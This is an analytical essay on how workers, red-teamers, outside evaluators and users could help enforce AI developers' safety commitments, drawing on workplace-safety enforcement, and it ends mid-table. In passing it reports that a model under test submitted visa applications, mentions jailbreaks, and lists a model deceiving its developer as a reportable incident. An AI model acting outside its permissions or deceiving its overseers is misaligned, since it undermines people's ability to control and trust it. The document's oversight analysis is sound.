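# Involving Workers, Testers and Users in Enforcing AI Developers' Safety Commitments

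## What AI developers have promised and who can hold them to it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 these companies have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to hold back or restrict models that lack adequate safeguards, and to tell governments when something goes wrong. Outsiders can rarely see whether a company keeps these promises, because the tests, their results and the release decisions are all internal.

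Some people are better placed than the general public to hold AI developers to their safety commitments. Employees run the developers' safety tests. Red-teamers, who may be staff, contractors or independent researchers, probe AI systems for dangerous behaviour or weak safeguards. Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. Affected users are people whom an AI system has harmed or put at risk, whether or not they chose to use it. A whistleblower is anyone who reports wrongdoing or danger, inside the organisation or to an outside body. Retaliation means dismissing or otherwise harming someone for raising a concern. How much could these people add to enforcement, meaning every step from detecting a breach to imposing a consequence for it?

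### What a frontier safety policy contains

AI developers make most of their promises in frontier safety policies, which state publicly which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The policies have different names (responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework, frontier safety framework), but all make conditional commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal form as an if-then pair. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, the protections must reach a matching level, and if the company cannot get them there, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can.

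Real commitments are looser. In the row on chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic writes, "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". ASL-3 is the company's name for a package of safeguards it already runs. The trigger is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage and use them. The safeguard is fairly concrete and includes filters against dangerous use at least as robust as the company's first generation, access controls for trusted users who get exemptions, continual red-teaming, and security controls.

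The test is vaguer. Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The row lists no consequence. Anthropic will publish updates in its Risk Reports, periodic public assessments of the danger its models pose, and it declines to guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. Williams and Freund, writing about the February 2026 version, thought it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even its firm commitments. Anyone trying to enforce this commitment would do best to start with the comparison to the first-generation filters, because a tester with access to both could run it, while nearly everything else depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

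Anthropic's policy is one of the more specific. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An earlier version of Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores don't measure the companies' conduct, and it is debatable whether a young industry's policies should resemble a nuclear operator's. The criticism of the wording is harder to dismiss. Most companies hedge their biggest decisions, including pauses, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something, and most policies also leave it unclear who has the final say. A developer that copied the best practices already in its competitors' policies would score 54%, which suggests that much of the vagueness is a choice.

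### Who can release a company from its promise

A frontier safety policy binds a developer only until the developer rewrites it. Anthropic used to call its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that text and dropped the implied promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. It also turned more demanding safeguards, such as security good enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own.

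Anthropic had reasons for the change, and Williams and Freund largely accept them. If one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered very burdensome measures or a pause. The promise had never been absolute, either. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in his post *responsible scaling policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

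To replace the old text, Anthropic only had to publish a new version and explain itself, even if the new text is more honest. It has issued four more versions since, and some of the edits add oversight. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, according to the change log (Anthropic, 2026). Eadicicco (2026) later reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development. This pause was limited and voluntary, and outsiders had no more say in it than in Anthropic's earlier decision to delete its promise to pause.

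A promise to a government at least adds a second party who can object. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed; the White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

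- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls again
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them

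The accord created no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and officials announced no mechanism for enforcing it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The pledges also had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. On 1 January 2027, anyone will be able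 to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not be able to learn whether the auditor found anything or who was told.

The administration does have a body to follow up, the Super Intelligence Force. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one leader is building a system through which developers would alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according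 to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Outsiders can punish a developer only for breaking a legal duty. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to comply with it, if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also prohibits these developers from making materially false statements about their compliance. Stelling and colleagues put the fine at up to $1 million per violation, but say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

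This lets a state enforce a company's own promise, but the company still writes the promise. The company can make a material change without any official's approval, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the document that California can enforce. The European Union does more to specify what companies must commit to. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk. A provider can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management.

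### Four steps from breach to consequence

Suppose a developer releases a model with weaker filters than its policy promises. To hold the company to its promise, people have to detect the breach, report it to someone who can act, verify the report, and impose a consequence.

Employees have by far the best chance of detecting a broken commitment. They build the filters and run the tests, and at Anthropic staff with ordinary clearance can read the Risk Reports without the redactions. But each employee sees only part of the work, and good security limits what they see even more. Anthropic recommends strong internal compartmentalisation once models can automate AI research. Red-teamers can show that a filter fails, but not whether management knew. Outside evaluators see what the developer agrees to show them. Affected users see the harm, usually late and with little idea of which safeguard should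 have stopped it. Regulators mostly see what companies send. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

Anthropic may also come to need outside red-teamers less. It runs a bug bounty with hundreds of participants, which pays outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met its goal of building an in-house method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all those participants together. This should help Anthropic improve the filters, but only the company sees what an in-house system finds unless it decides to publish the results.

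People who notice a problem need somewhere to report it. Anthropic's staff have an anonymous internal channel for suspected violations of the policy, and SB 53 gives some employees protected routes for reporting. Red-teamers in a bug bounty report to the company whose safeguards they have bypassed. Any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The definition is also narrow, covering only death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model or after a developer loses control of one, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. It does not cover a skipped test or a weak filter that nobody has yet exploited. Developers must report qualifying incidents within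 15 days, or within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Reports can be mistaken or malicious, and a true one can be hard to prove. Verifying a report takes access to the model and the test records, so the job falls mainly to outside evaluators and regulators. Employees can help by telling them which records to ask for, red-teamers by handing over an attack for someone else to repeat, and users by supplying the conversation that went wrong. Anthropic already has a third party check its main procedural commitments once a year. Under the February 2026 text, outside review of its Risk Reports was compulsory only if the model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic judged that it had redacted the report significantly. Outside evaluators may get more access. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs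 a bill in the House of Representatives that would make developers embed outside evaluators in their development process. SB 53 makes a smaller contribution by requiring a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, so the evidence should still exist if an investigator gains the power to demand it.

The power to penalize developers lies mostly with regulators and courts. California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which these duties begin to apply, and a far smaller share of what the largest developers earn. Affected people can also sue. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball reports that the claimants invoke a state computer-fraud statute and cite SB 53 to argue that the autonomous nature of the incident does not excuse the company. Employees,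 red-teamers and evaluators cannot impose fines, but they can publish what they know, resign or refuse to work with the developer, and hope that embarrassment leads it to change. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed included channels for telling relevant outsiders about failed checks and an obligation to fix the problems that tests find.

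### Three arrangements from workplace regulation

Labour inspectors face a similar problem. They cannot be in every workplace, and the people who see the hazards are often people the employer can dismiss. Regulators, employers and unions have tried several ways of involving those people in enforcement, and three of these methods have been used long enough to learn from.

In a complaint-triggered inspection, the regulator visits because a worker or someone else has reported a problem. Regulators also carry out programmed inspections, which they schedule themselves, by risk or at random. In a complaint-triggered inspection of an AI developer, an official with the power to read test records would visit because an employee had said that a test never took place.

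A joint safety committee is a firm's standing body of worker and manager representatives that looks for hazards and recommends remedies. It can act without waiting for an accident or a complaint. At an AI developer, the committee might include safety researchers elected by their colleagues and the managers who approve releases.

Co-enforcement is a lasting arrangement in which a public regulator and an organisation of workers or affected people share enforcement work. The organisation might find witnesses or teach people to recognise a violation, while the regulator keeps the power to inspect and punish. In the AI industry, the organisation could be a staff association, a professional body for red-teamers or a group that represents users.

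## Why reports from insiders could change a company's behaviour

Complaint-triggered inspections, joint safety committees and co-enforcement all depend on people close to a company reporting what they know. The usual argument that such reports would change the company's behaviour comes from the economics of deterrence. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed how the public can combat illegal behaviour by changing the chance of discovering and convicting offenders, and the size and form of the punishment. On this view, a company breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. If a developer would gain $2 million by skipping a promised test and lose $10 million if caught, it will run the test only if it puts the chance of getting caught above 20%.

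### How reports raise the chance of getting caught

Let a be the chance that a programmed inspection detects the breach, n the number of insiders who know about it, r the chance that each of them reports it, and q the chance that a regulator confirms what it hears and acts on it. If the insiders decide independently, they all stay silent with probability (1 − r)^n. The company gets away with the breach only if the inspection misses it and no report succeeds, so the overall chance of detection, D, is:

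D = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − q(1 − (1 − r)^n))

As an invented example, suppose that a is 0.05, q is 0.5, and ten insiders know about a violation, each with a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then about 18%, and D is 13.7%, compared with 5% from programmed inspections alone. The table changes one number at a time and multiplies D by $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

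| Case | D | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator ignores reports (q = 0) | 5.0% | $50,000 |
| Insiders rarely report (r = 0.005) | 7.3% | $73,000 |
| Starting case (r = 0.02) | 13.7% | $137,000 |
| Programmed inspections detect twice as much (a = 0.10) | 18.2% | $182,000 |
| Regulator confirms and acts on every report (q = 1) | 22.4% | $224,000 |

Following up every report does more here than doubling what programmed inspections find. But if insiders rarely report, doubling inspection findings does more: with r at 0.005, doubling a brings D to 12.2%, while following up every report brings it to only 9.6%. A regulator that receives almost no reports should therefore encourage more reporting, or inspect more, before it hires people to process reports.

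A higher chance of being caught deters a company only in proportion to the penalty, though, and California's fine is small compared with these companies' revenue. The penalty also includes lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment, which probably matter more to an AI developer than the fine.

Deterrence depends on what the company expects, so it can work without anyone filing a report, and it can also fail without anyone noticing. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) points out that employers who know their workers are unlikely to complain expect fewer inspections and fines, which makes it cheaper to break safety rules. Workers' willingness to report depends in turn on what they expect of the regulator. San Francisco's labour standards office concluded that vulnerable workers tend to stay silent because they fear retaliation and doubt that an agency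 can recover their wages (Patel and Fisk, *California Co-Enforcement Initiatives that Facilitate Worker Organizing*). In the formula, a fall in q would therefore lower r too. If q halves to 0.25 and r drops to 0.005 as a result, D is 6.2%, barely better than with no reports at all.

Companies sometimes break rules without weighing the gains against the penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite note in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that some don't know the rules, some have poor management systems, and some think the rule is wrong. Executives may want to comply while middle managers, whose careers depend on short-term financial results, cut corners. In these cases, a report can help even if no penalty follows. If an executive believes that a safety test took place and an engineer knows that it didn't, telling the executive may be enough to correct the problem.

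### When every witness can leave it to the others

The formula assumes that ten insiders decide independently whether to report. But real colleagues see the same evidence, fear the same manager and take cues from each other's silence. If all ten would make the same decision, they count as one person, and D drops from 13.7% to about 6%. Each may also stay quiet because somebody else could report instead.

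*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a game. Every witness gains b if at least one of them reports, and anyone who reports loses c, which is smaller than b. A witness who reports gets b − c, while one who stays silent gets b if someone else reports and nothing otherwise. In the equilibrium where all n witnesses report with the same probability p, the two options are equally good, so the chance that the other n − 1 all stay silent, (1 − p)^(n−1), equals c/b. The chance that nobody reports is therefore (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

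If reporting costs half as much as the benefit, there is a 25% chance that two witnesses both stay silent. With ten witnesses, each reports only about 7% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 46%. In the detection formula, this lowers D from 41% with two witnesses to 31% with ten. Adding witnesses therefore makes detection less likely, whereas it made detection more likely when r was fixed. As the group grows, the chance of silence approaches c/b, so in a large company the personal cost of reporting matters far more than the exact number of people who know. An employee who expects to lose a career may face a cost greater than b, and is then better off staying silent, however few colleagues know.

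In laboratory experiments, groups get a volunteer more often than this equilibrium predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, with a benefit of €10 and a cost of €5 or €8. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one, although the equilibrium predicts that about four in five such groups would have none at the higher cost. Only four of these groups were larger than 15, so the experiment provides little evidence about very large groups. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, similarly found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but that fewer of the larger groups ended up with no volunteer.

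Some insiders may report a problem because they want to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to everyone in a group except one member, whom any of the others could help by giving up $1 or $4. Between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered at the first possible moment, even though waiting might have let someone else pay. If 15% of employees were like this, a group of ten would contain at least one about 80% of the time, but a group of two only 28% of the time. This is some reason to worry about compartmentalisation, which reduces the number of people who know about a problem. Cost still mattered, because when help was anonymous, 21% of subjects wouldn't give up $1 even as the only possible volunteer, and 40% wouldn't give up $4.

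An experiment closer to whistleblowing gave less encouraging results. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019), one player divided a pot of money whose size only some of the other players knew. These insiders could reveal the size, and close to 60% did so when they were the only one who could. When a second insider could also reveal it and neither had anything to gain, the share fell to 20%. If the two decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is then only 36%. The share did not fall in this way when insiders stood to gain from revealing the size.

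None of these subjects risked their job, and all of them understood the situation, whereas an AI engineer may be unsure whether a missing test is a breach. I expect c to be much higher in practice than in any laboratory, so protection from retaliation, and perhaps payment, could matter a lot. A developer could also make one named person responsible for reporting a skipped test, so nobody can assume a colleague will do it.

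### Leaving or speaking up

An employee who has lost faith in a company's safety work can also resign. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) distinguished exit (members quitting an organisation or customers switching to a competitor) from voice (staying and pressing for change). He questioned economists' heavy reliance on exit to discipline failing organisations.

Exit, whether by quitting a job or switching products, has weaknesses as a way to enforce safety commitments. When an employee resigns, managers learn that someone is unhappy, but they and others may not learn which test failed. The company also loses a witness, and the people who care most about safety may leave first, leaving behind colleagues who are less likely to object. Customers can switch AI models if they dislike the answers, but they can hardly compare safeguards they cannot see. Exit is also no use to someone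 harmed by a weapon that a stranger built with an AI system's help.

Voice is also difficult because the person who speaks up bears the burden, while everyone shares the benefit. Grittner and Johnson make this point about workplace complaints, and suggest that unions can help by explaining workers' rights, handling the complaint and protecting the person who made it. This support lowers c in the volunteer's dilemma.

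Exit and voice can also strengthen each other. Managers have more reason to listen to a researcher whom a competitor would readily hire, and a researcher who resigns and publishes the reasons is using both. But that researcher can usually do this only once, and afterwards can no longer see what the company does. A regulator who wants to know whether a developer keeps a promise for years therefore needs people who can speak up while remaining at the company.

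### Giving a third party the regulator's powers

So far the regulator has been neutral and has acted on a report with probability q. But regulators can come to share the interests of the companies they regulate, which is called regulatory capture. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the conditions for capture are hard to avoid because they are also the conditions for good regulation.

The political scientist John Scholz gives the example of a factory and its regulator. If the factory cooperates in good faith and the regulator is flexible about the details, the factory removes 100 tons of sulphur from its emissions for $2 million. If it cheats and the regulator stays flexible, it removes 50 tons for $1 million. If it does the minimum and the regulator insists on the letter of the rules, it removes 75 tons for $3 million. Both sides prefer good faith to hostility, but the factory gains most by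 cheating a flexible regulator. Cooperation can last if the two expect to keep dealing with each other and the regulator punishes cheating, then forgives the factory once it complies again.

Such repeated dealings are more likely when a regulator oversees a few companies in one industry and the same inspectors, who often come from that industry, keep returning. Companies can also win these inspectors over more easily. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee a handful of companies and would probably have to recruit from them, so both the advantages and the danger could be unusually large.

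Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a weight, α, that the regulator puts on the company's payoff, with the remaining 1 − α on the public's. Suppose, for example, that undetected cheating is worth 4 to the company and 1 to the public, while cheating followed by punishment is worth 2 to each. The regulator values letting the cheating pass at 4α + (1 − α), or 1 + 3α, and punishing it at 2. It therefore prefers to do nothing once α exceeds one third, even if it takes no bribe and still gives the public's payoff some weight.

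Some sympathy for the company can be useful, because it stops a regulator from imposing needless burdens on one that is already cooperating. The aim is to keep that reasonableness while making sure that somebody still punishes cheating. Their solution is tripartism, which adds a public interest group to the dealings between company and regulator and gives it three things:

- access to all the information the regulator has
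- a seat at the table when the company and the regulator negotiate
- the same legal standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute

The group can have interests of its own, as a trade union does in workplace safety. There, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting, receive the report, and bring the case if the inspector unreasonably refused to. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote in 1992 that most Australian states had recently reformed workplace safety along these lines.

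To cheat safely, a company now has to win over every group with standing as well as the regulator, while its gain from cheating stays the same. In the detection formula, a captured regulator that ignores all reports leaves D at 5%. A third party that could take over and prove half of them would bring D back to 13.7%. Such a group needs access to the test records as well as standing, because without them it has little to take to court. Access alone would leave it dependent on the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for giving groups both "purely theoretical", and the details would be difficult to work out in AI regulation.

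### How the third party could fail

A company could capture the third party as well. It might offer the group's leaders money or jobs, or the leaders might come to believe that what is good for the company is good for everyone. Employee representatives who own shares in an AI developer would have a financial reason to be lenient with it. Ayres and Braithwaite propose competition as a safeguard. Members should be able to vote out leaders who betray them, and rival groups should be ready to take over, so a company could never be sure it had captured everyone.

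This safeguard requires information about regulatory deals to be open to all members of many groups. That is a serious problem for AI, since a regulator cannot circulate instructions for defeating a biological weapons filter to thousands of people. A few representatives with security clearance could read them, but their members would have to trust their account. I think this is the weakest point in applying tripartism to AI. Publishing whether a test took place and whether the model passed would help without revealing how to defeat the filter.

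The third party might also have aims other than enforcing the rule. Union leaders can win votes by staging a dramatic confrontation, even if they lose it, and a campaign group may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. An AI group that wanted all frontier development to stop, or a staff association in a pay dispute, could use a minor breach as leverage. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups chase symbolic victories mostly when they have no share in real decisions, and that giving them one would make them more practical. This is plausible for a union that wants safer machines, but less so for a group that objects to the machines existing. Such a group would still have to persuade a judge, and the company and the regulator could both give evidence against it if they disagreed.

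Finally, the third party could send the regulator so many weak reports that inspectors have less time for good ones and for programmed inspections. If this halved both q and a in the starting case, D would fall from 13.7% to 7.0%, about as low as if insiders had become a quarter as likely to report.

False accusations do further damage if some of them succeed. Let E be the chance that a company which keeps its promises gets punished anyway. Breaking the rule then adds only D − E to the chance of punishment, so the company breaks it when the gain exceeds (D − E) times the penalty. With D at 13.7% and E at 5%, the deterrent falls by more than a third. Ayres and Braithwaite make the related argument that third parties who lack information accuse companies that comply and overlook ones that cheat, and that both mistakes make compliance less worthwhile. They would therefore give third parties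 more information, although a worried regulator might want to give them less.

Researchers can check in ordinary workplaces whether complaints mostly lead inspectors to real hazards. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has data on every inspection since the late 1970s, including whether a complaint prompted it and which violations the inspector found.

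## Inspections triggered by workers' complaints

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts enforce safety rules in most private workplaces but can inspect very few of them. Sojourner and Yang (2022), in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, report 83,380 inspections in 2014 for 9.1 million private workplaces, or about one for every 109. According to Grittner and Johnson, workers' complaints prompted 19% of OSHA's inspections between 2006 and 2016, and about 60% were programmed (scheduled by the agency). Together these figures suggest that complaints lead to inspections at roughly one workplace in 570 each year.

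Other labour agencies depend much more on complaints. Complaints led to 78% of inspections by the federal Wage and Hour Division in 2004, and the agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work relies on them entirely. OSHA is more useful to study because it uses both methods on a large scale, so researchers can compare them.

### From a complaint to a site visit

OSHA developed its current system for handling complaints after it neglected one. In 1975, about 70 workers at a company in Virginia were found to have high blood levels of Kepone, a pesticide linked to liver damage and sterility. A former employee had already complained to OSHA, which gave the case low priority and did not inspect. According to *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* (2004), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, OSHA then started inspecting in response to virtually every complaint, even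 anonymous ones, and soon had an overwhelming backlog. It later gave priority to written, signed complaints, and in 1996 it switched to sorting complaints mainly by how serious the alleged hazard was.

Under the 1996 rules, a compliance officer takes down the complaint. The local office sends an inspector if the hazard could kill or seriously injure someone, or if a current employee has signed a written complaint with reasonable grounds for thinking that the employer has broken a specific standard. In most other cases, an officer phones the employer and faxes a description of the alleged hazard. The employer must then find out whether the complaint is valid and send OSHA proof that the hazard is gone.

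Officials told GAO that the phone and fax method had saved time and eliminated the backlog. It did so by leaving most of the verification to the company that the worker had complained about. For less serious hazards, if a worker is too frightened to sign the complaint, OSHA will probably fax the employer instead of sending an inspector. OSHA tries to hide complainants' names from employers, but in a small workplace the boss may be able to guess who complained.

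How OSHA handled a complaint also depended on which local office received it. GAO interviewed officials from 42 of the 80 local offices and found that the offices differed in who evaluated complaints, how they treated signed ones, and whether they pursued hazards that no specific standard covered. OSHA required its regions to audit this work every year, but only five of the ten did. The chance that a regulator confirms a report and acts on it, which is q in the previous section's detection formula, would therefore have varied between offices for reasons unrelated to the hazard.

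Many officials also said that complaints were sometimes inaccurate, either because complainants lacked the expertise to judge a hazard and overstated it, or because disgruntled former employees and business competitors misrepresented conditions on purpose. GAO recommended that OSHA do more to get accurate information from complainants. The Department of Labor replied that it was already doing enough and didn't want to discourage employees from asking for inspections. GAO interviewed 52 randomly selected officials by phone but only six employees who had complained, so its account of inaccurate complaints comes mostly from the people who processed them.

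In fiscal years 2000 and 2001, OSHA inspectors found serious violations, meaning hazards with a substantial probability of causing injury or death, at half the worksites they visited because of a complaint. They found them about as often in programmed inspections of workplaces with high injury rates. Workers' complaints therefore identified dangerous sites about as well as OSHA's injury records did, although GAO worried that a 50% rate meant inspectors were visiting too many sites without serious violations.

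This does not mean that half of all complaints were true, because OSHA had already screened out many of the less serious ones, an inspector may find a different violation from the one the worker reported, and an employer may fix a hazard before the inspector arrives. For the same reasons, the figure is not an estimate of q, which also covers complaints that never led to a visit.

Employers have recently had less to fear from a successful complaint. Documented's *One Year After Trump Vowed to Make America Great Again* (2026) describes a report that found federal enforcement of wage and safety law brought in an average of $385 million a year in restitution, damages and penalties between 2009 and 2024. The total since President Trump took office in 2025 was $130 million, a drop of 66%. These figures combine OSHA with the Wage and Hour Division, so safety penalties alone may have fallen by more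 or less than 66%.

### Whether inspections reduce injuries

Complaints can help in this way only if inspections make workplaces safer. The best evidence that they do comes from California, where the state safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

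Li and Singleton reached a more limited conclusion in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2019). They studied a federal programme that targeted workplaces for inspection if their injury rate was above a cutoff. Using a regression discontinuity design, they compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups were probably similar, but the first was more likely to be inspected, so a difference in their later injuries should be due to the inspections. Li and Singleton found that inspections reduced injuries that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a job transfer, but only in the calendar year after the inspection cycle. They found no effect on other kinds of injury, and the improvement was clearest in manufacturing.

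Inspections therefore seem to work, though it is less certain for how long or in which industries. In both studies, a regulator chose the workplaces at random or by injury rate. An inspection triggered by a complaint might do more good, because the inspector knows where to look, or less, if the inspector checks only the reported machine. Nobody has randomised which complaints get a visit, although OSHA could do this with the less serious complaints it now handles by phone.

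### Whether complaints come from the most dangerous workplaces

Industries with more injuries generally have more complaint inspections. GAO found that companies making metal products had the highest rate of complaint inspections in 2001 and the third-highest rate of injuries and illnesses. Grittner and Johnson found a similar pattern when they grouped workplaces by county and industry, so that all the construction firms in one county, for example, formed one group. Groups with more serious accidents in one year tended to have more complaint inspections the next, after allowing for employment, local poverty and several other differences.

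However, the relationship is weak. In *Why Complain?* (2005), Weil and Pyles found that violations of labour standards predicted very little of the variation in how often workers complained. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* similarly finds that, under the main federal laws on wages and safety, complaint rates differ greatly between industries but compliance explains a relatively small part of the difference. These findings are compatible with GAO's, because complaints can be somewhat more common in dangerous industries even if most of the variation comes from other things, such as whether workers know their rights or can afford to lose their jobs.

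Most research on this question takes its records of violations from inspections, and inspectors may never visit the places where people stay quiet. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) avoided this problem in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* by surveying retail and food service workers directly. They found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards, but only 26.5% of those who had experienced them had complained. That rate is far higher than the 2% chance of reporting in the previous section's invented example. But violations such as unpaid overtime cost workers money, which gives them a personal reason to complain, while an employee who reports a danger to the public has less to gain.

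Workers' silence is a bigger problem for enforcement if those in the most danger are also the least likely to complain. Grittner and Johnson found that in agriculture, construction and manufacturing, industries in counties where they employed a larger share of Hispanic workers had higher rates of serious accidents but lower rates of complaint inspections. An agency that relied on complaints alone would send too few inspectors to workplaces with many Hispanic workers. Where the share of Black workers was higher, both rates were slightly lower.

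### What happened when complaining became more frightening

Hispanic workers in the US are more likely than others to be undocumented immigrants, or to live with one, and may worry that any contact with the government could get someone deported. In July 2005, immigration agents pretending to be OSHA officials told a largely Hispanic group of construction workers at an air force base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to attend a mandatory safety meeting. The agents arrested the undocumented workers who came. Complaints to OSHA then fell substantially at the state's workplaces with many Hispanic workers, but hardly changed at those with few.

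Fear of immigration enforcement can still deter workers from complaining. Paula Flores, a Mexican farm worker who has lived in the US for nearly three decades, spoke to the Los Angeles Times (2025) after immigration raids around Bakersfield, California. If employers threatened workers with immigration enforcement, she said, "Obviously, nobody would report anything."

A single raid is weak evidence, since something else might have changed in North Carolina that year. Grittner and Johnson therefore used a much larger natural experiment, an immigration enforcement programme called Secure Communities. When local police fingerprinted someone they had arrested, the programme automatically sent the prints to the immigration authorities, who could begin deportation. It started in Harris County, Texas, in October 2008 and reached every county by January 2013. The delays had largely practical causes,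 such as a shortage of fingerprint scanners.

The method compares complaints over time, between counties, and between workplaces with many and few Hispanic workers. Suppose that one county joins the programme and a neighbouring county has not yet joined. In the county that joins, complaints fall from 10 to 7 on farms with mostly Hispanic workers, and from 10 to 9 in factories with few. In the neighbouring county, they fall from 10 to 9 in both. Complaints fell by two more on the first county's farms than in its factories, while the neighbouring county had no such gap. The method attributes this gap to the programme, because a general decline would have affected the factories too, and a decline in farm complaints everywhere would have appeared in both counties.

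Grittner and Johnson did this for thousands of county-industries from 2003 to 2016. Leaving out the control variables, they estimated:

asinh(complaints) = β₁ × SC + β₂ × SC × H

SC is the fraction of the year in which the county took part in Secure Communities, and H is the Hispanic share of the workforce before the programme began. β₁ is the programme's effect where no workers are Hispanic, and β₂ is the extra effect where all of them are. The function asinh can handle zeros but otherwise works like a logarithm, so they read the results as percentage changes. They repeated the calculation with serious accidents in place of complaints.

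The table gives the results from their 2020 draft. Each row shows the change in workplaces with more Hispanic workers relative to the change in those with fewer.

| Comparison | Average number of workers in the county-industry | Complaints | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Hispanic and non-Hispanic workforces | At least 96 | −18% | +16% |
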